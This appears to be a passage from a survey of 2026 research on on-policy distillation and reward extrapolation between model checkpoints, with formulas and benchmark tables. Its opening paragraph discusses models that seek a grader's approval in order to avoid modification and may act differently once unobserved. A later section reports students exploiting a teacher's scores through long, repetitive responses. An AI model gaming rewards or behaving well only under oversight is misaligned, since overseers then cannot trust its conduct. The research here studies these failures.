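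A large grader gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since they look the same while a grader is present, but they could lead to different behavior once the grader no longer has influence over the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some other motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks.

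## Training a new model on the difference between two others, 2026

In 2026, several research groups ran the two conversions in sequence. They read a reward from a pair of checkpoints, saved from the same model before and after a stage of training, and then trained a different model on that reward. The target is much like the one emulated fine-tuning computes during decoding, but the new model learns it and then runs without the checkpoints.

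The work starts from on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from another's token probabilities. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen among the method's users.

### Distillation as penalised training

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour. In the older form, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token. Training lowers the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning with checked answers gives one number for a whole response.

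Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is a special case of penalised fine-tuning. Write π_T for the teacher. Minimising the divergence means maximising the average of log π_T − log π_θ over the student's responses. Subtracting log π_ref from both terms leaves the difference unchanged and gives

E[log(π_T / π_ref)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

This objective is an expected reward minus β times a KL divergence, with the teacher's log-ratio as the reward and β = 1. The optimal student is identical to the teacher, because any model is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. The reference model cancels out, so it can be any model.

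The exact gradient credits each token with the difference in log-probability at that token and at every later one. Yang and colleagues follow common practice and use only the difference at the token itself, which makes training less noisy but ignores the token's effect on later ones.

### Giving the reward more weight

The two terms need not have equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number λ, which does the work of 1/β. The optimal policy is then

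π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) (π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ / Z(x)

and its logarithm is

log π* = log π_T + (λ − 1) log(π_T / π_ref) − log Z(x)

The target has the same form as in realignment at decoding time, so a λ above 1 acts like a weaker penalty in the teacher's own training. It moves the target beyond the teacher, in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. The researchers call this reward extrapolation and the resulting method ExOPD.

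In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the teacher is the optimal policy for β = 1, with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Setting λ = 1.25 gives a student with probabilities of 0.126, 0.263 and 0.612. This raises the average reward from 1.35 to 1.49 without any new information about the responses.

To test this on real models, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, once on 57,000 hard mathematics problems and once on 25,000 programming problems. The two trained models were the teachers. The student started as a copy of the original Qwen3-4B, which was also the reference model. Distillation took 50 steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

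| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Giving the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score only to 46.9. When λ was below 1, the students' accuracy and response length were between those of the original model and the teacher. Raising λ to 1.5 could destabilise training and lower accuracy.

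An example with one token shows why raising λ from 1.25 to 1.5 matters. Suppose the reference model gives the token a probability of one in a billion, the teacher gives it one in a thousand, and both give nearly the same probabilities to all other tokens. The ratio between the teacher's probability and the reference model's is then a million. With λ = 1.25, the target multiplies the teacher's probability by about 32 before rescaling, which makes it about 3 percent. With λ = 1.5, the target multiplies it by 1,000, so a token the teacher rarely uses gets about half the probability after rescaling. Responses also grew longer as λ rose, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the length bias of implicit rewards is the cause.

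The gain in mathematics shrank when the teachers had more training. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the mathematics teacher scored 51.9 percent, and ExOPD added only 0.3 points to that. In programming, ExOPD still added 1.2 points to the teacher's score of 63.1 percent. Extrapolation may partly make up for reinforcement learning that stopped early.

One student can also learn from both teachers, each of which scores the problems in its own subject. With ExOPD, this student scored 47.7 percent in mathematics and 62.0 percent in programming, above both teachers. Applying ExPO to the average of the teachers' weights produced a model that scored 45.0 and 62.6 percent without further training.

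### Choosing the reference model

The reference model cancels out only when λ = 1. Rearranging the objective for other values gives

(λ − 1) E[log(π_T / π_ref)] − KL(π_θ ‖ π_T)

so the student stays near the teacher and earns extra reward for tokens that the teacher favours more than the reference model does. When a small student learns from a large teacher, the easiest choice of reference is the student's own starting model. The log-ratio then contains every difference between the two models, including knowledge that the student lacks and habits of phrasing that the teacher had before its reinforcement learning.

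Suppose the teacher gave the word "Therefore" a probability of 0.5 both before and after reinforcement learning, and the student gives it 0.05. With the student as the reference, the log-ratio is log 10, or 2.3. At λ = 1.25, the target multiplies the teacher's probability for the word by 1.8 before rescaling, even though reinforcement learning didn't change that probability. With the teacher's own earlier checkpoint as the reference, the log-ratio is zero and the word gets no extra reward.

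Yang and colleagues tested this correction by distilling their Qwen3-4B teachers into Qwen3-1.7B, and it improved ExOPD's average in both mathematics and programming. The correction requires running a larger reference model, and the earlier checkpoint may not be available. They could not get one for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a larger teacher they also used. Even with the student as the reference, a 4-billion-weight student scored 45.3 percent in mathematics with ExOPD, compared with 42.6 percent with plain distillation.

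### Transferring only the change

ExOPD still pulls the student towards the teacher, which does harm if the student is already better. Such a case arises naturally, because reinforcement learning is much cheaper on small models. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, proposed to train a small model and transfer only the change to a larger one. Their method, Direct-OPD, dates from July 2026. It maximises

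E[log(π_T / π_Tref)] − α KL(π_θ ‖ π_S)

where π_Tref is the teacher before its reinforcement learning, π_S is the student's starting model and α is the weight of the penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to π_S (π_T / π_Tref)^(1/α). If the teacher is optimal for a reward r with penalty β, the student's target is the optimal policy for r with penalty αβ, measured from the student's own starting model.

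The table compares the targets on a question with one right and one wrong answer. The student initially assigns the right answer a probability of 0.60. The small teacher assigned it 0.30 before reinforcement learning and 0.50 afterwards. The last column uses λ = 1.25 and α = 1.

| Method | Target before rescaling | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | π_T | 0.50 |
| ExOPD, student's starting model as reference | π_S (π_T / π_S)^λ | 0.47 |
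| ExOPD, teacher's earlier checkpoint as reference | π_T (π_T / π_Tref)^(λ−1) | 0.55 |
| Direct-OPD | π_S (π_T / π_Tref)^(1/α) | 0.78 |

Only Direct-OPD improves this student. With the student as the reference, ExOPD makes the student worse than the teacher, because it moves the student toward the weaker teacher and then past it. When the teacher started from the same model as the student, π_Tref equals π_S, and the two methods have the same target if λ = 1/α.

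Like the other methods, Direct-OPD works token by token. At each position in a response that the student has written, the algorithm takes the student's 16 most likely next tokens and computes the small pair's log-ratio for each. It then raises or lowers each token's probability according to its log-ratio, weighted by how likely the student is to choose it. Using all 16 tokens gives a less noisy update than using only the one the student chose. The algorithm ignores the log-ratios of later tokens, but at the teacher's optimum a token's own log-ratio already includes the change in expected reward from what follows. However, that expectation assumes the small model writes the rest, and the student may continue differently.

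The right α depends on the scale of the log-ratio, which nobody can recover from the two checkpoints. Direct-OPD therefore adjusts α after each training batch, raising it by 1 percent if the average weighted log-ratio was positive and lowering it by 1 percent if it was negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. This is meant to stop the student from optimizing a signal that is already strongly positive. The rule is a heuristic and does not follow from the formula for the target. In the example, the average log-ratio is positive from the start, so α would climb to 2.5, and the target for the right answer would fall from 0.78 to 0.68.

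### Gains for students stronger than the teacher

Feng and colleagues took their main teacher from JustRL, a project that had applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They transferred the change produced by that training to three students and tested them on AIME, a US mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

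| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before and after reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B before and after Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B before and after Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B before and after Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The last two students started above the trained teacher and still improved. Plain distillation from the same teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B to about 50 percent on AIME 2024. The Qwen students' most likely tokens still differed from the teacher's, so their gains did not come from imitation. A second teacher, trained by a different group on different data, raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0 percent. Feng and colleagues also applied the two changes to this student one after the other and report that the gains added up.

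Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors. The Polaris project had reached a similar score by direct reinforcement learning on the same model, using 32 A100s for at least a week. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, which already existed.

A fairer comparison includes the time spent training the small model. Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B, which took about 160 hours on 32 processors. The same number of steps on R1-Distill-7B took about 320 hours. The transfer added four hours on eight processors, so training the small model and transferring the result took roughly half as long as training the larger model directly. It also gave the larger model higher accuracy than the same number of steps of direct reinforcement learning. A small model trained for only 300 steps had less to transfer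 than later versions.

### When a higher reward is not better

The log-ratio was an unreliable measure of progress. Feng and colleagues trained students with several fixed values of α and found that the best value differed between teacher-student pairs. A higher average log-ratio went with the best accuracy in one pair but with worse accuracy in another. Developers using this method therefore still need problems with known answers to decide which version of the student to keep.

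Long responses made the signal worse. The researchers trained students for 40 steps with responses cut off at about 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. The longest limit moved the student furthest in the direction of the teacher's change but gave the lowest accuracy, 45.6 percent compared with 48.8 percent for the shortest. They attribute this to the text late in a long response being unlike anything the small models would write. Both models may then give the next token a tiny probability, which makes the log-ratio unreliable. A weak KL penalty has a similar effect because it lets the student generate such text.

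Training on short responses was enough to change the student's behaviour on long ones. On 64 fixed responses, the student trained with the 2,000-token limit had moved towards the teacher's change at token positions up to about 16,000.

### Teachers trained without a KL penalty

The log-ratio can be read literally as the teacher's reward only if the teacher's training balanced a reward against a KL penalty. For teachers trained without the penalty, that reading is an analogy. Yang and colleagues set the penalty to zero in the reinforcement learning that produced their Qwen3-4B teachers, and Feng and colleagues did the same for the teachers they trained themselves. (The JustRL teacher and the second teacher came from other groups.)

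The targets are well defined even without the assumption, which is needed only to replace log(π_T / π_Tref) with r/β and conclude that the student is learning from the teacher's reward. Without it, the experiments still show that a change in token probabilities that improved one model can also improve another, or improve the same model further. How well this works depends on how much of the change was improvement and how much was accidental, and the formula doesn't separate the two.

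### Limiting extreme log-ratios

Papers from August to November 2026 propose fixes for several problems with the implicit reward. Two of the papers deal with tokens like the one in the earlier example, whose log-ratio is so large that it dominates the target.

*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives every token its own λ. The student always learns to match the teacher, but the extra reward for going beyond the teacher shrinks quickly where the two disagree. A token chosen by the student keeps 48 percent of its extra reward if the teacher gives it about 10 percent more probability than the student does, and 5 percent if the teacher gives it about 22 percent more. A second rule sets the overall strength for each batch.

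In the mathematics tests, REOPD scored 47.66 percent and ExOPD scored 47.47 percent, a difference of about seven correct solutions out of 3,840. REOPD's main benefit is that it avoids a search for the best fixed λ, which was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for programming. Without that search, it scored close to or slightly above the best fixed λ in each setting. However, the weights measure agreement between student and teacher, so they offer no protection where both are wrong.

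*D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) limits the target directly by capping its KL divergence from the teacher at each position, usually at 1. With a limit of 1, a token that has a probability of 0.1 percent under the teacher can have at most about 22 percent under the target, however large its log-ratio. The direction of extrapolation combines two log-ratios, one between the teacher and its earlier checkpoint and one between the teacher and the student's starting model, and gives more weight to the smaller.

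The limit accounts for only part of D2-OPD's success. Removing it lowered the average score in one setting from 47.2 to 43.3 percent, still far above ExOPD's 32.1 percent. D2-OPD also uses the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over the target's tokens, so the student learns about tokens it would rarely choose itself. With this change but no extrapolation, the score was 34.2 percent, versus 27.6 percent for plain distillation.

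### Replacing the signal

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, stop using log-ratios. Their method, RIDE, compares the hidden representations of the teacher and its earlier checkpoint at every layer, on text written by the student. It then trains the student's representation towards

h_T + (λ − 1)(h_T − h_Tref)

where h_T and h_Tref are the teacher's representations after and before reinforcement learning. This requires all three models to share an architecture and a starting point, so it can't transfer a change from a small model to a large one. It also leaves the conversion between rewards and probabilities behind, although the sum has the same form as the ExOPD target.

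The researchers give two reasons for working with representations. First, the matrix that turns representations into token scores weakens much of the change. In one teacher, the matrix's 512 weakest directions contained 79.8 percent of the squared change in the representation but only 30.0 percent of the squared change in the token scores. Second, ExOPD's estimate of the extra reward is noisy, because it uses only the one token that the student happened to choose, and its variance grows with (λ − 1)².

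The noise argument explains failures at large λ better than at λ = 1.25. Li and colleagues measured the variance of the whole ExOPD signal and found it was lowest near λ = 1.14. The variance is quadratic in λ, so it should be no higher at 1.25 than at 1, yet ExOPD did worse than plain distillation at 1.25 in the same experiment. A check on the direction of the model's change is more convincing. RIDE scored 56.4 percent with the real change, 55.0 with a random change of the same size, and 54.5 with no extrapolation.

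Another problem is that the largest differences between two models are often in style. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, measured the gap between teacher and student log-probabilities on 8,192 mathematics responses. The gap averaged 1.23 for words and formatting related to style, compared with 0.35 for mathematical tokens, which means much of the training in distillation goes toward copying the teacher's style.

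SD-OPD takes the size of each update from the difference between another pair of models, the student and its own base model. It keeps an update only if the teacher would change the token's probability in the same direction. After each round of training, it recomputes the difference with the new student. In effect, the student keeps changing in the direction of its earlier fine-tuning, with the teacher as a filter.

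SD-OPD raised average mathematics scores by 7.8 to 10.4 points over plain distillation in five pairings. Its effect on style was more modest. With the same filter, updates based on the teacher's differences were 3.7 times as large for style as for mathematics, compared with 3.1 times for updates based on the student's own differences. This shift may be too small to explain the gains in mathematics.

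### Students that exploit the teacher's preferences

Even plain distillation can lead a student to exploit its teacher's scores. Cui and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no fine-tuning. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, but 99.4 percent of its responses reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38 percent contained severe repetition. Only 2.1 percent of the teacher's own responses reached the limit, and none contained severe repetition.

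The cause was visible before training. When the researchers ranked the untrained student's responses by the teacher's scores, the highest-scoring ones were unusually long and repetitive. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict, so once the student starts to repeat itself, the teacher gives the next repetition a high probability. A student that matched the teacher at every token would rarely start to repeat, so the failure also depends on training falling short of that match.

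The researchers tried two remedies. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2 to 13.2 percent, although it discarded about 90 percent of the responses. Starting from a student that had already imitated good examples raised it to 16.4 percent, and the repetition never developed. Both remedies leave the teacher unchanged and limit how often it scores bad responses. These experiments did not use a checkpoint pair, but extrapolation would presumably make the problem worse, because it gives more weight to whatever the teacher scores highly.

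Cui and colleagues also asked whether successful distillation teaches a student to solve problems it could not solve before. With JustRL's model as the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B improved from 20.9 to 37.1 percent on the AIME problems. The original student, given up to 1,024 attempts, also solved every problem that the trained student solved in 256. The comparison favours the original student because it had more attempts at some problems. The result still suggests that distillation mostly made existing solutions more likely, as expected from a method that reweights the student's own responses.

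### Does extrapolation hold up?

The papers on REOPD, RIDE, D2-OPD and SD-OPD all compare against ExOPD, so they also test the February result. The table gives average mathematics scores in percent. Scores from different papers are not comparable because the tests and training settings differ.

| New method | Teacher and student | Plain distillation | ExOPD | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
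| REOPD | Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 47.5 | 47.7 |
| RIDE | R1-Distill-1.5B after and before reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| RIDE | Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| D2-OPD | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| D2-OPD | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| D2-OPD | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |
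| SD-OPD | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.9 | 47.1 | 52.6 |

ExOPD beat plain distillation in four of these seven tests. In another SD-OPD test, with a teacher from the MiMo family, ExOPD scored 44.4 percent and plain distillation scored 50.7 percent. Li and colleagues tested four pairs of models, including Llama and Phi models, and ExOPD scored below its teacher on all four. RIDE's average was above the teacher's on all four pairs, but on three the margin was within the normal variation between training runs.

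The length of training may explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and on the R1-Distill pair ExOPD reached its best score by step 150 and then declined. Yang and colleagues used 50 steps for students of the teacher's size and had noticed that more steps could make results worse. How much the teacher had learned may also matter. Reinforcement learning had tripled the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher, whereas the Qwen3-4B teacher in the RIDE tests had improved by less than three points. A log-ratio that reflects so little improvement gives ExOPD little to extrapolate, and the Qwen3-4B teacher's student ended 14 points below where it started.

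In the test with the 30-billion-weight teacher, no earlier checkpoint was available, so Fang and colleagues used the student's starting model as the reference for both ExOPD and Direct-OPD. ExOPD scored 33.8 percent and Direct-OPD scored 44.5 percent. The gap of almost 11 points came from differences in how strongly the two methods weighted the log-ratio and how they estimated each update.
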